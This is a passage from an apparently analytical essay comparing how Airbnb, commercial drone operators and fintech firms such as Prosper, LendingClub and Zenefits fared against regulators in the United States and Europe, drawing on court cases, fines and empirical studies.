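Housing activists and the hotel workers' union thought the law too weak and put a stricter one, Proposition F, on the ballot for November 2015. It would have limited every short-term rental to 75 nights a year and made Airbnb remove unregistered listings or pay fines. According to BuzzFeed News' *Airbnb Is Beating Regulations On Its Home Turf In San Francisco*, it would also have allowed neighbours to sue over violations.

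Airbnb spent $8.4 million opposing a San Francisco measure to restrict its rentals. Hamilton and Romney reported in *Measure To Restrict Airbnb Rentals Loses In San Francisco* that the measure's supporters raised about $800,000. Airbnb's campaign advertised heavily on local television, made more than 225,000 phone calls and knocked on doors more than 235,000 times. The company also had to apologise for the tone of some of its advertising. Voters rejected the measure by 55 percent to 45, and Fortune (2015) calculated that Airbnb had spent more than $113 per vote on its side.

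Seven months later, the supervisors unanimously adopted the part of Proposition F that Airbnb had most reason to fear, penalties for platforms that carried unregistered listings. The new ordinance allowed fines of up to $1,000 a day for each one. Most hosts had still not registered, and the city could not find them without Airbnb's help.

Airbnb sued in federal court, relying mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. In response, the city rewrote the ordinance so that the offence was taking a fee for booking an unregistered home, whatever the website displayed. In November 2016 the judge refused to block the revised version because it regulated the company's own transactions rather than what its hosts posted. In 2019 a federal appeal court used similar reasoning to uphold a Santa Monica law.

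In a May 2017 settlement with San Francisco, Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway agreed to collect registration numbers, send the city details of their listings and remove any the city found invalid. Listings in San Francisco fell by roughly half when the final deadline passed in January 2018. Hosts had already been required to register for three years by then, so the new requirements on platforms are the most likely cause.

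### New York's Local Law 18

Since the late 1960s, long before Airbnb existed, New York City has allowed rentals of under 30 days only if a permanent occupant shares the home and there are no more than two guests. The city estimated that by 2018 it had 60,000 illegal listings, and that as many as 18,000 permanent homes were being used as illegal short-term rentals. Before the new law, UPGO, an urban research group at McGill University, forecast that without further regulation 68 percent of the revenue from listings in New York would come from illegal bookings. Airbnb therefore had little reason to help the city find those bookings.

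For years the city relied mainly on fining hosts. Inspectors had to work out which apartment a listing referred to, get inside and find guests who would talk to them. Neighbours' complaints provided too few leads. In 2023 the city received almost 3,000 complaints, while a single website had more than 38,000 active listings at the start of the year. Even if each complaint had concerned a different home, the complaints would have covered fewer than one listing in twelve. If a host earned $20,000 a year from an illegal rental and had a one-in-twelve chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected fine would be only about $400, so the host would keep renting.

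Earlier attempts to involve the platforms had mostly failed in court. Airbnb challenged a 2016 state law against advertising illegal rentals, and settled when the city agreed to enforce it only against hosts. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a city law requiring platforms to hand over data about hosts every month, finding that it was probably an unreasonable search.

The City Council passed Local Law 18 in December 2021, and it became law the following month without the mayor's signature. Hosts must register with the Office of Special Enforcement, the city agency that polices short-term rentals, and prove that they live in the home. The agency also checks that each listing offers a stay with the host present and for no more than two guests. Rent-regulated apartments and public housing are ineligible, and owners can put whole buildings on a prohibited list. Platforms must confirm that a registration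 is valid before processing a booking, and they face fines of up to $1,500 for each unlawful transaction.

Under this last requirement, if Airbnb earns $90 on a three-night stay, the fine is about seventeen times its revenue from the booking. The company is also far easier to catch than a host, because its own records show every payment. Enforcement now targeted a few platforms instead of tens of thousands of people, which made the platforms a chokepoint in the sense used earlier. Klossner (2025), in *Testimony to the New York City Council Committee on Housing and Buildings*, said that the law left the old restrictions unchanged but "made enforcement of existing protections far more efficient". Klossner runs the agency and was defending its work, but San Francisco's experience supports the claim.

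*The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compared Chicago with three other cities after Chicago began registering and taxing short-term rentals. Active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4 percent over two years relative to the comparison cities, but the effect was statistically significant only after the platforms began sending the city detailed data. Because the rules were already in force by then, this is good evidence that the data made the difference.

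Airbnb called Local Law 18 a de facto ban and sued again. A state judge dismissed the case in August 2023, and enforcement began on September 5. The defeat was prominent, but Airbnb could easily afford it. In its lawsuit, the company put its 2022 revenue from short-term rentals in the city at $85 million, about 1 percent of its worldwide total.

### Where the listings went

Listings for short stays in New York City fell from about 13,500 in August 2023 to fewer than 3,000 in December, according to figures from the data company AirDNA in Travel Weekly's *Airbnb crackdown is a windfall for New York City hotels*. Airbnb puts the eventual decline at about 92 percent. The city had 3,522 registered hosts by the middle of 2026, according to Brick Underground (2026).

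Few of the missing listings seem to have become ordinary rented homes. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* (2026), a data analysis published as a blog post, found that by January 2024, 44 percent of the affected listings had left Airbnb and 42 percent had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, which the law does not cover. Another 7 percent had become private rooms, and the rest were still taking short bookings, some of them legally. Business also moved across the river to Jersey City and Newark, where Airbnb activity has risen by 241 percent since the law took effect.

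Some registered hosts still break the rules. Wahi (2026), in *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally*, reports a city estimate that 27 percent of approved listings were doing so, up from 20 percent ten months earlier. A platform can check that a registration number is valid, but it cannot tell whether the host is at home. The city revoked only 17 registrations in the year to June 2026. Still, the violations probably involve about a thousand listings, in a city that once had 60,000.

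### Rents and house prices

The main argument against short-term rentals is that they take homes from local people. This claim is hard to test because tourism and rents both rise when a neighbourhood becomes fashionable, whether or not one causes the other.

The best evidence comes from Barron, Kung and Proserpio's *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents* (2021), which covers the whole United States. It combines the number of Google searches for Airbnb with the number of hotels, restaurants and similar businesses in each zip code in 2010, before Airbnb was large. Searches rose over time for reasons that had little to do with any particular neighbourhood. As more people heard of Airbnb, listings should have grown fastest in places that already attracted tourists, so the paper tests whether rents in those places also rose faster as searches increased.

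This method works only if tourist areas were not becoming more expensive at those times for some other reason. The paper checked this in zip codes that never had any Airbnb listings and found no sign that the more touristy ones had become more expensive.

They estimated that a 1 percent increase in listings raises rents by 0.018 percent and house prices by 0.026 percent in a zip code with a typical share of owner-occupiers. The effect is larger where landlords own more of the homes, because they can switch between tenants and tourists. These effects are small, but listings were growing very quickly. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they estimated that Airbnb contributed about one-fifth of the average annual rise in American rents and one-seventh of the rise in house prices.

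Studies of single places point the same way. Garcia-López and colleagues (2020) found that Airbnb had raised rents in Barcelona by 1.9 percent in the average neighbourhood and by about 7 percent in those with the most listings. Koster and colleagues (2021) compared homes on either side of municipal boundaries around Los Angeles, where some cities had restricted short-term rentals and their neighbours had not. The restrictions halved the number of listings and lowered house prices by about 2 percent.

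In New York, the benefit to tenants has been hard to detect. Applied literally, the estimate by Barron and colleagues implies that an 80 percent fall in listings would lower rents by almost 3 percent, or about $1,000 a year on a $3,000-a-month apartment. The blog analysis compared rents in neighbourhoods with many short-term rentals and those with few, and estimated a saving of $52 a year. The margin of error runs from an increase of $71 to a saving of $175.

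Part of the gap is easy to explain. A landlord who switches to 30-night stays does not return the apartment to the ordinary rental market, and an estimate based on gradual growth in short-term rentals may not hold for a sudden collapse. The blog's method would also miss any benefit that spread across the city, because it compares neighbourhoods only with one another. But a large effect was unlikely anyway, because short-term rentals made up just 0.59 percent of New York's rental stock before the law.

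### Hotel prices and the hosts' reply

Airbnb responds to its critics that the law has hurt travellers without helping tenants. In *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*, the company points out that the vacancy rate has not changed and rents have kept rising. This is weak evidence by itself, since rents might have risen faster without the law, but it is consistent with the blog's result.

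The law probably raised hotel prices, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), written for Airbnb, cites an academic estimate of 14.4 percent. A hotelier who spoke to Skift (2024) called the explanation "murky", because foreign tourists were returning and migrants were occupying some of the city's hotel rooms. Airbnb itself reports a 7.4 percent rise over the first year but doesn't separate the law's effect from other causes.

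One would expect travellers to lose in a city like New York. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) describes Farronato and Fradkin's finding that the gains from home-sharing are concentrated where hotel capacity is short. New York's hotels were 84 percent full in the year to March 2026, at an average of about $336 a night.

Salinger and his co-authors also estimate that hosts lost $197 million in the law's first year, after expenses and taxes, or about $7,900 for each listing that disappeared. They compared bookings in the years before and after enforcement began, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. The fall was so abrupt that this error may be modest.

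The losses extended beyond Manhattan landlords. The densest cluster of short-term rentals was in Southeast Queens, near Kennedy airport, where many hosts were homeowners renting out a spare floor. According to the blog analysis, a lost listing had been worth almost six months of the local median income in the poorest fifth of the city's zip codes, compared with about two months in the richest fifth.

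These homeowners are the sympathetic users Barry and Pollman's theory calls for, and the campaign to loosen the law relies on them. A bill by Brooklyn council member Mercedes Narcisse would let residents of one- and two-family houses host four adult guests and be away during the stay. Lawmakers from middle-class Black neighbourhoods that depend on the rental income supported it, while housing advocates opposed it (The Real Deal, 2025). Klossner told the council that such bills could draw 320,000 rented homes into the tourist market, and that one- and two-family houses lack the sprinklers and alarms needed for short-term rentals.

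The bill lapsed at the end of 2025. Narcisse reintroduced it in April 2026, and it was still in committee in early December. Airbnb's more limited requests have not succeeded either. In March 2026 it asked for a two-month pause during the football World Cup, and the council's leaders refused. On November 30 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed allowing short-term rentals in hosts' primary homes wherever their leases permit. City Hall replied that it was not seeking changes, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

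### Barcelona and the European Union

Barcelona intends to go further than New York and end all rentals of tourist flats, including those it had licensed. The city stopped issuing new licences for tourist flats in 2014, and in 2016 it fined Airbnb €600,000 for advertising unlicensed ones. In June 2024 the mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would let its roughly 10,000 remaining licences expire by November 2028. He said that rents had risen by 68 percent in ten years.

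The plan relies on a 2023 Catalan law that turned open-ended licences into five-year ones in places with a housing shortage. Owners regard this as expropriation without compensation, while the regional government says the five years are the compensation. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in March 2025. A municipal election due in May 2027 may be a greater threat to the plan, since it comes before the licences expire.

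The EU's highest court ruled in December 2019 that Airbnb was an online intermediary and that France could not prosecute it for lacking an estate agent's licence. Uber had made a similar argument in the same court and lost. The ruling was of limited help to Airbnb because the court held in 2020 that cities such as Paris could require permits for short-term rentals to protect the supply of housing. Hosts without a permit could therefore be breaking the law even though Airbnb was free to run its website.

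An EU regulation that has applied since May 20, 2026 combines host registration with reporting by platforms. A country or city that requires hosts to register must let them do so online and give them a number promptly. Platforms must display the numbers, check a sample of them, and send the authorities the address, number of nights and number of guests for each listing, normally once a month. Authorities can order the removal of listings with invalid numbers. The regulation leaves limits on rentals to national and local governments. A city with a 90-night limit can now use the platforms' data to count the nights, which New York's check at the time of booking does not do.

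### Why ride-hailing kept more of its gains

Airbnb still operates in San Francisco, New York and Barcelona, so it passes the first test of success, survival. It won a change in the law only in San Francisco, and the city later tightened the terms. By contrast, Uber and Lyft have kept most of what they won in the United States.

Opposition from established businesses does not explain the difference. The Mercatus Center's *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'* argues that platforms do best where old rules protected incumbents, citing both Uber and Airbnb. Hotels fought Airbnb much as taxi owners fought Uber, and hotels gained from Local Law 18. But limits on short-term rentals also protect residents. New York's two-guest limit dates from a 1967 proposal to prevent overcrowding and neighbourhood decline, long before hotels faced competition from websites.

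A better explanation is that most of Uber's passengers live in the city where they ride and can vote against a mayor who threatens the service, while Airbnb's guests are mostly visitors. A family that pays more for a hotel in New York has no vote there and may never know about the law. The hosts do vote, but there were only tens of thousands of them, in a city with more than two million rented homes. Tenants worried about rent oppose them, as do neighbours who complain of late parties, rubbish and strangers ringing the wrong doorbell. Ride-hailing also suffered a political setback in New York in 2018, when its harm to residents and drivers had become obvious.

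If this explanation is right, Airbnb should do better when the decision moves away from the neighbours, and in Arizona it did. In 2016 the state legislature barred cities from banning short-term rentals. Towns such as Sedona complained that they were losing their housing, and in 2022 the legislature let cities require permits but not cap the number of rentals. Most states protected ride-hailing companies from city rules in this way, but far fewer did the same for Airbnb, and New York's state law reinforced the city's restrictions.

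Short-term rentals are also easier to police once a city has the data, because an apartment has a fixed address that an official can compare with a register. A car with an unlicensed driver looks like any other and soon drives away. New York's code, as published by American Legal Publishing, requires the city to publish every registration online with its address and links to its listings, so a tenant can find out in a few minutes whether the apartment next door is registered.

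## Commercial drones in the United States

When cities resisted Uber and Airbnb, the companies could sometimes appeal to a state government. A company that wants to fly drones commercially in the United States has no such alternative to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls the country's airspace from the ground up. Cities have some say over where drones take off and land, but they cannot authorise a flight that the FAA forbids. Their power to add restrictions is also limited. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of a drone ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, because they conflicted with federal law.

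Uber entered Portland through its suburbs, but a drone operator could not have done the same because the FAA regulates drones in the suburbs as well as the city. The FAA also faced less public pressure than a mayor does, because its administrator is not elected and few Americans had used a drone service that they might miss. But a drone that hit an aeroplane could kill people who had no part in the decision to fly it, and the public would blame the FAA for allowing the flight.

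### The early ban and the Pirker case

The FAA's ban on commercial drones began as a policy statement. In 1981 the agency published voluntary safety advice for people who flew model aircraft, such as staying below 400 feet, and some businesses later treated this advice as permission. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) rejected this interpretation, stating that nobody could fly a drone without specific authority and that the advice covered only hobbyists. A company could get an experimental certificate for research or crew training, but not for paid work. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, had been pressing the agency to keep unregulated drones out of their airspace, according to its *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007).

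Some operators still claimed their flights fell in a legal gray area, including a newspaper photographer in Spokane, Washington, who filmed a local event from 30 feet up in January 2014. "There is no gray area," an FAA spokesman told Poynter (2014). The agency usually asked such operators to stop instead of fining them. By February it had approved only one commercial operation, which used a ScanEagle drone in the Arctic.

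Offenders were easier to find than Uber's drivers had been. The FAA (2014) said it often learned of illegal flights from the public or other businesses, and sometimes from the internet. An aerial photographer has to show pictures to win customers, and those pictures are evidence of the flight.

Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, tested the FAA's authority. In October 2011 he flew a small drone around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. According to the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the FAA alleged that he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, went through a tunnel with traffic in it, passed within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and aimed the drone at a person who had to dodge. In June 2013 the FAA fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying, which a formal regulation forbade. Only the policy notice forbade commercial flying.

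In March 2014 an administrative judge, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the fine. He held that Pirker's drone was a model aircraft, and that the FAA had always treated model aircraft differently from the "aircraft" in its regulations. He wrote that the agency's reading would let it prosecute somebody for throwing a paper plane. He also thought the 2007 notice could not bind the public, because the FAA had not followed the procedure for making a rule.

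The FAA appealed at once, which suspended the decision, and in November the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reversed it. The board relied on the wording of the law, which defines an aircraft as any device used for flight and makes no exception for small or unmanned ones. It returned the case to the judge to decide whether Pirker had flown recklessly. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 and, as Thompson Coburn (2015) noted, did not admit wrongdoing.

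The FAA's victory was narrower than it looked. The board confirmed that the agency could punish dangerous flying by any drone but, according to Mondaq, did not address the FAA's argument that a drone used for business could not be a model aircraft. The case therefore never fully tested the ban on paid flights. The ban survived because the agency's basic power was now clear and few companies wanted to spend three years finding its limits.

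According to AVweb's *Drone Pilot Settles With FAA Over Video Flight*, Pirker's lawyer thought the case had pushed the FAA to find new ways of approving commercial flights. The timing gives this view some support. In February 2012, Congress had allowed the agency to exempt commercial drones from some requirements, but the agency began receiving petitions for exemptions only in June 2014, three months after Geraghty's decision. Film companies were also asking for permission, however, so the case was at most part of the reason.

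### The SkyPan penalty

In October 2015 the FAA proposed a much larger fine, $1.9 million, for SkyPan International, a Chicago company that photographed views for property developers. The fine was for 65 unauthorised flights between March 2012 and December 2014. Forty-three of them were in restricted airspace over New York without clearance from air traffic control, according to *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*. Law360 (2015) interpreted the proposed fine as a clear message of deterrence, because SkyPan was an established business and the FAA had described no egregiously reckless flying.

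SkyPan settled with the FAA in January 2017 for $200,000. The company admitted nothing and said it had never had an accident. Vanian (2017), in *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*, reported that it would owe another $150,000 if it broke the rules again, and the same amount if it broke the terms of the settlement. The $200,000 was the largest drone penalty the FAA had collected, according to AIN's *FAA, SkyPan Settle Charges of Alleged Improper Drone Flights* (2017).

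The proposed fine came to about $29,000 a flight, and the settlement to about $3,100. Both are far more than the $2 a trip in the earlier example of a ride-hailing company paying its drivers' fines, mostly because a taxi inspector penalises only the trip he observes, while the FAA charged SkyPan for nearly three years of flights at once.

But SkyPan did not lose its chance of a licence. The FAA had authorised it to fly in April 2015, six months before proposing the fine. In comparing early entry with waiting, the loss from exclusion was therefore close to zero, and a photographer with rich enough clients might have thought the early flights worth $200,000. The agency still pursues such cases. In August 2026 it proposed a fine of $289,215, or about $19,000 a flight, against Gorge Drones, a company in Washington State, for spreading fertiliser on 15 occasions without the required certificate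 (FAA, 2026).

### From exemptions to Part 107

The 2012 act set a deadline of September 30, 2015 for integrating drones safely into American airspace (Werfelman, 2012, *Joining In*). Until general rules were ready, Section 333 of the act let the government decide that a particular drone could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, the usual approval of an aircraft's design and condition. Each company had to petition separately. SkyPan's exemption, which was typical, required its drones to stay below 400 feet and at least 500 feet from uninvolved people and buildings. The pilot also needed a licence to fly crewed aircraft, so a photographer might have to take flying lessons to operate a three-pound drone.

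The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014. About a dozen companies had one at the beginning of 2015 and more than 1,000 by August, when the agency was approving roughly 50 a week, according to Fortune (2015). It had simplified the process that March by dropping the requirement for a separate authorisation for most flights below 200 feet. There was still a backlog of several thousand petitions, according to a Bard College drone study.

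About 90 percent of the nearly 3,000 companies with exemptions by early 2016 had less than $1 million in annual revenue and fewer than ten employees, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AUVSI Releases Interactive Analysis of Commercial UAS Exemptions* (2016). Nobody knows how many other companies flew drones without applying for an exemption.

General rules, known as Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016. They let anyone who passes a written test fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for money, without an airworthiness certificate. Flights originally had to be in daylight, below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight, unless the FAA granted a waiver. JD Supra (2016) observed that the rules largely matched the conditions of the exemptions, so the early petitioners had in effect tried them out. Businesses filed 398 waiver requests in the first 15 days, according to sUAS News' *Part 107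 Statistics the first 15 days* (2016).

Judged by the three tests of success, drone operators got the law changed, but on the FAA's terms. The change also showed that the agency had badly underestimated demand. In 2014 it expected at most 7,500 small commercial drones by 2018. By 2025 it was forecasting more than a million by the end of that year. This supports Kang's argument that a regulator cannot learn what the public wants from a product while keeping it off the market.

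### Hobby flyers

Hobbyists needed no FAA approval, and the 2012 act barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft that met certain conditions. Drone makers could also sell to the public without permission, because the law regulated flights, not sales. DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the market, made about 65 percent of the drones named in the commercial exemptions, so hobbyists and businesses often flew the same machines under different rules. Without an exemption, an estate agent could film a house for fun but not to help sell it.

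The agency began requiring hobbyists to register their drones in December 2015, when there were already far too many to supervise individually. About 300,000 owners registered in the first month. GPS World compared this with the 3,000 commercial exemptions. A hobbyist, John Taylor, challenged the requirement, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck it down for model aircraft because of the 2012 act. Congress restored it that December and repealed most of the hobbyists' special protection the following year.

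Enforcement remained difficult because a hobbyist can launch from any park, has no customers and may leave before an inspector arrives. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, though many cannot be confirmed. In September 2017 a hobby drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. Its owner was flying it from more than two miles away and learned of the collision only when investigators contacted him. In January 2025 another hobby drone made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Both aircraft landed safely.

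### Why delivery companies asked first

A delivery company that flies illegally is easy to find, because it flies from the same place every day and its drones carry its name. It also depends on insurers and partners that could refuse to support illegal flights. Ordinary business insurance usually excludes aircraft, so the company needs specialist cover, which insurers have little reason to sell for illegal flights. Its partners are large retailers and hospitals with their own lawyers. Amazon has even more to lose, because it moves parcels on cargo planes whose operators also depend on the FAA.

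Part 107 was of little use to delivery companies because it required drones to stay within their pilots' sight, too short a range for most deliveries. A waiver can extend that range, but not for carrying other people's goods for pay. The companies therefore had to qualify as air carriers under rules written for small charter airlines, and ask for exemptions from the parts that made no sense without a crew on board. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the first drone company to get an air carrier certificate, in April 2019. Amazon followed in August 2020 and Zipline, which began by delivering medical supplies, in June 2022.

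While they waited, all three companies went abroad. Wing tested its drones in Australia in 2014 and opened a regular service in Canberra in 2019, with the regulator's approval. Wing reached 100,000 deliveries in August 2021, at least half of them in Logan, a city near Brisbane. Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, at the government's invitation. It had done most of its work in Africa when it made its millionth delivery in 2024, and it passed two million by early 2026.

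Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, announced the company's drone delivery project on television in December 2013 and hoped to start deliveries within four or five years. In 2015 an Amazon executive complained to a Senate committee that by the time the FAA approved a test drone, the company had replaced the model. By then Amazon was testing in Canada. It made its first delivery to a customer in December 2016, near Cambridge, England, and did not deliver to American customers until December 2022.

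The companies had to go abroad to find a regulator that would approve them sooner, so they were not deploying ahead of regulation. Permission abroad did not guarantee a business. Amazon had cut back its British project by 2021 without turning it into a regular service, which suggests that the FAA was only part of the reason for Amazon's slow progress in the United States.

The FAA has brought companies in gradually through supervised trials, which resemble regulatory sandboxes. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a pilot programme that ran from 2017 to 2020. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the programme's successor, BEYOND, ended in 2025 and that the agency announced a second phase in August 2026 with eight new state, local, tribal or territorial governments. By December 2025, companies,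 individuals and public safety agencies had obtained more than 1,000 waivers outside these programmes for flights beyond the pilot's sight.

### Part 108 and the right of way

The FAA now proposes to replace most of these case-by-case decisions with a general rule, Part 108. An operator would get a permit for a smaller fleet or a certificate for a larger one, and could then routinely fly drones beyond visual line of sight, normally below 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met agreed technical standards, instead of going through the certification that crewed aircraft need. The rule would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company, whose staff could supervise many automated flights at once.

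Private pilots object most strongly to a proposed change in the right of way. At present, a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. Many aircraft carry an ADS-B Out transmitter, which broadcasts their position so that others can avoid them. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would have to give way to a Part 108 drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the busier classes of controlled airspace, and for the most densely populated areas.

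Some pilots cannot easily comply. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and many crop dusters fly where the law does not require one. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, also reports a concern that officials could use the broadcasts to catch pilots who break noise rules. Pilots can give way only to drones they have seen, and small drones are hard to see from a moving aircraft, so the change would more reliably determine fault after a collision than prevent one.

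Private pilots' groups would prefer drones to carry a second way to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, such as a camera or a microphone. Drone companies reply that extra equipment adds weight, which makes a collision worse. Cameras can also mistake birds for aircraft, and microphones pick up wind and traffic.

The FAA's compromise is a cheap portable transmitter that any pilot could carry. In 2024 tests, however, the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it pointed and the aircraft's construction could each weaken the signal, and these losses could multiply. The agency had already set standards for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer had made one. In January 2026 it reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

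The audit office mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants every aircraft, including drones, to share its location electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. It has not decided who will develop the technology, and it has not set milestones for drones beyond 2026. Officials told the auditors that they had spent their limited resources on the new rule and on waivers. The transport department accepted the recommendation to make a fuller plan. General Aviation News (2026) summed up the audit as telling the FAA to "move faster", which is fair as a description of the advice on planning, but the auditors did not urge the agency to approve flights with less evidence.

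Work on Part 108 began in 2021. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule, but the agency took almost fifteen, publishing the proposal on August 7, 2025. The law allowed another sixteen months, until December 7, 2026, for the final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the text since July 10, but Ryan reported on December 3 that the final rule had still not appeared. If the FAA misses the deadline, no flights become legal automatically, so operators must keep applying for waivers and exemptions. Work would remain after publication too, since industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard the rule as the start of large-scale commercial flying.

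### What the delay cost and what it prevented

The case that the FAA was too slow is strongest for small drones flown within sight. In its 2007 notice, the agency announced a study of a special category for small, slow drones flown in view of the operator, which is close to what Part 107 legalised nine years later. The rule also came eleven months after Congress's 2015 deadline.

Industry estimated that Part 107 could be worth $82 billion to the economy over ten years, or about $7.5 billion for the eleven months of delay if spread evenly. The transport department at the time valued preventing one death at about $9.6 million, so on these figures the delay would have had to prevent nearly 800 deaths to offset the loss. The industry had reason to exaggerate, and thousands of companies were already flying under exemptions, so the true loss was surely much smaller. But even if it was one-tenth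 of the industry's figure, the delay would have had to prevent about 80 deaths. Hobbyists were flying hundreds of thousands of similar drones during those months with far less supervision, and no drone caused a fatal collision with a crewed aircraft. This is good evidence that the wait for the rule was longer than safety required.

It is harder to fault the FAA for delaying routine flights beyond the operator's sight, though the delay has real downsides. Without routine approval, delivery stays confined to limited areas (DRONELIFE, 2026), and Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule allowing these flights could also transform emergency response and infrastructure inspection. In Rwanda, Zipline's drones got blood to hospitals more than an hour sooner than cars could. The gain is probably smaller in an American suburb with good roads, where the parcel may be a meal. The hobbyists'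 record is weak evidence that flights beyond sight are safe, because most hobbyists' flights stay within sight, and the drone owner in the Staten Island collision had broken the rule requiring this.

The technical problem of avoiding collisions is also still unsolved. Most waivers rely on receiving other aircraft's broadcasts, but transport officials told the auditors that this method alone is not reliable enough. This is a reason not to allow many more flights until detection improves, but it also means that the existing waiver system may be less safe than its slowness suggests. Broadcasts would not have helped in October 2025, when two Amazon drones on approved delivery flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other.

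## Financial technology

A drone company had to persuade only the FAA, while a financial company in the United States may have to satisfy several federal agencies and a separate regulator in every state where it has customers. This gives it more chances to find a friendly regulator, but it also gives more officials the power to stop it. Existing law usually covers its product, because most new financial products resemble an old one, such as a loan, a security or a bet. The dispute is therefore usually about which rules apply.

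### Prosper and LendingClub

Prosper opened to the public in early 2006 as a website where people could lend money to strangers. Borrowers posted requests, lenders bid to fund part of each loan, and each lender received a note that paid out only as the borrower repaid. Federal law requires a company to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about their risks before selling them to the public. According to Vator's *SEC calls for Prosper to shut down*, Prosper argued that it was merely a venue for matching lenders with borrowers. Uber later made a similar argument to California's regulators.

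The SEC concluded that Prosper's notes were securities because lenders hoped for a profit and relied on the company to check borrowers and collect payments. In November 2008, the SEC ordered Prosper to stop selling the notes unregistered (*Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2008). Prosper had probably expected this. According to an order by the State of Connecticut, it had applied to register its notes in November 2007 but kept selling unregistered ones until October 14, 2008.

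The SEC imposed no fine. State regulators settled for $1 million a week later, according to NASAA's *Prosper Marketplace Inc. Enters Settlement With State Securities Regulators* (2008). Prosper could probably afford that. It had charged borrowers between 1 and 3 percent on about $174 million in loans, or between $1.7 million and $5.2 million, and it also took a yearly fee from lenders. The interruption was more damaging, because Prosper made almost no new loans for nine months.

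Prosper's lenders then sued it. A lawyer quoted by Finovate had pointed out that buyers of unregistered securities can sue to undo the sale, so lenders whose borrowers defaulted could demand their money from Prosper instead. More than a third of the loans made before the order defaulted. Prosper settled the lenders' class action in 2013 for $10 million, ten times the state penalty.

LendingClub started a similar service in 2007, also without registering. But it stopped taking lenders' money in April 2008, before anyone ordered it to, and spent six months registering. It reopened in October, just as Prosper was closing, and had the market largely to itself until the following July. When LendingClub sold shares to the public in 2014, investors valued it at more than $5 billion. Prosper never caught up, partly because of its timing and partly because it had accepted riskier borrowers.

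LendingClub could withstand the pause because lending depends less than ride-hailing on being the largest service in a city. A lender loses very little by waiting six months for a better-run website.

Both companies survived, but neither got the law changed. Prosper asked Congress to move online lending from the SEC to a consumer regulator, and the House agreed in 2009, but the final act only ordered a study. State regulators took even longer to satisfy. In a consent order with California's financial regulator (California DFPI, 2013), Prosper was still settling the status of notes it had sold since 2009.

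### Zenefits

Zenefits, founded in 2013, gave small companies free staff-management software and earned commissions as their health-insurance broker. Every state requires people who sell insurance to hold a licence, but Zenefits hired salespeople faster than it could get them licensed and let many of them sell anyway. In Washington State, unlicensed employees had sold or serviced more than 80 percent of its policies by August 2015. Its founder, Parker Conrad, also wrote a program that made staff appear to be working through California's compulsory 52-hour online course while they did something else.

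Zenefits reported some of these problems to regulators itself, and Conrad resigned in February 2016. California fined the company $7 million, half of it suspended, and New York fined it $1.2 million. The SEC found that Zenefits had misled investors about its compliance and collected nearly $1 million, over half of it from Conrad. Investors had valued Zenefits at $4.5 billion in 2015. The company cut its valuation to $2 billion the next year to compensate them, and in 2017 it dismissed almost half its staff.

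Zenefits' customers did not protest. In *Proof Startups Can't Afford to Ignore the Law*, Klain (2016), a venture capital firm's lawyer who had worked in the White House, thought the public had tired of rich startups appealing for its support: "The public roots for underdogs, not unicorns." His explanation may be partly right, but Zenefits had won a popular campaign only a year earlier. In 2014 Utah's insurance department ruled that the company's free software was an illegal inducement to buy insurance. Zenefits and its supporters objected loudly, and the legislature changed the law in 2015.

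The two Zenefits disputes involved the same company and the same kind of regulator, so the rules themselves must explain the different outcomes. Utah's rule against free software kept prices up for other brokers, and enforcing it would have taken the free software away from customers. Enforcing the licensing rule didn't hurt customers, because Zenefits could provide an identical service by making its salespeople take the course. Zenefits stayed in business until TriNet, a larger company, bought it in 2022, but it never challenged the licensing laws and had to follow them.

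### Libra and the payment companies

In June 2019 Facebook and 27 partners announced Libra, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a steady value against ordinary money). A reserve of bank deposits and government bonds would back each unit. No American law dealt specifically with stablecoins, but Facebook promised not to launch Libra until American regulators had approved it. Libra therefore shows what can happen when a company seeks approval first instead of deploying ahead of regulation.

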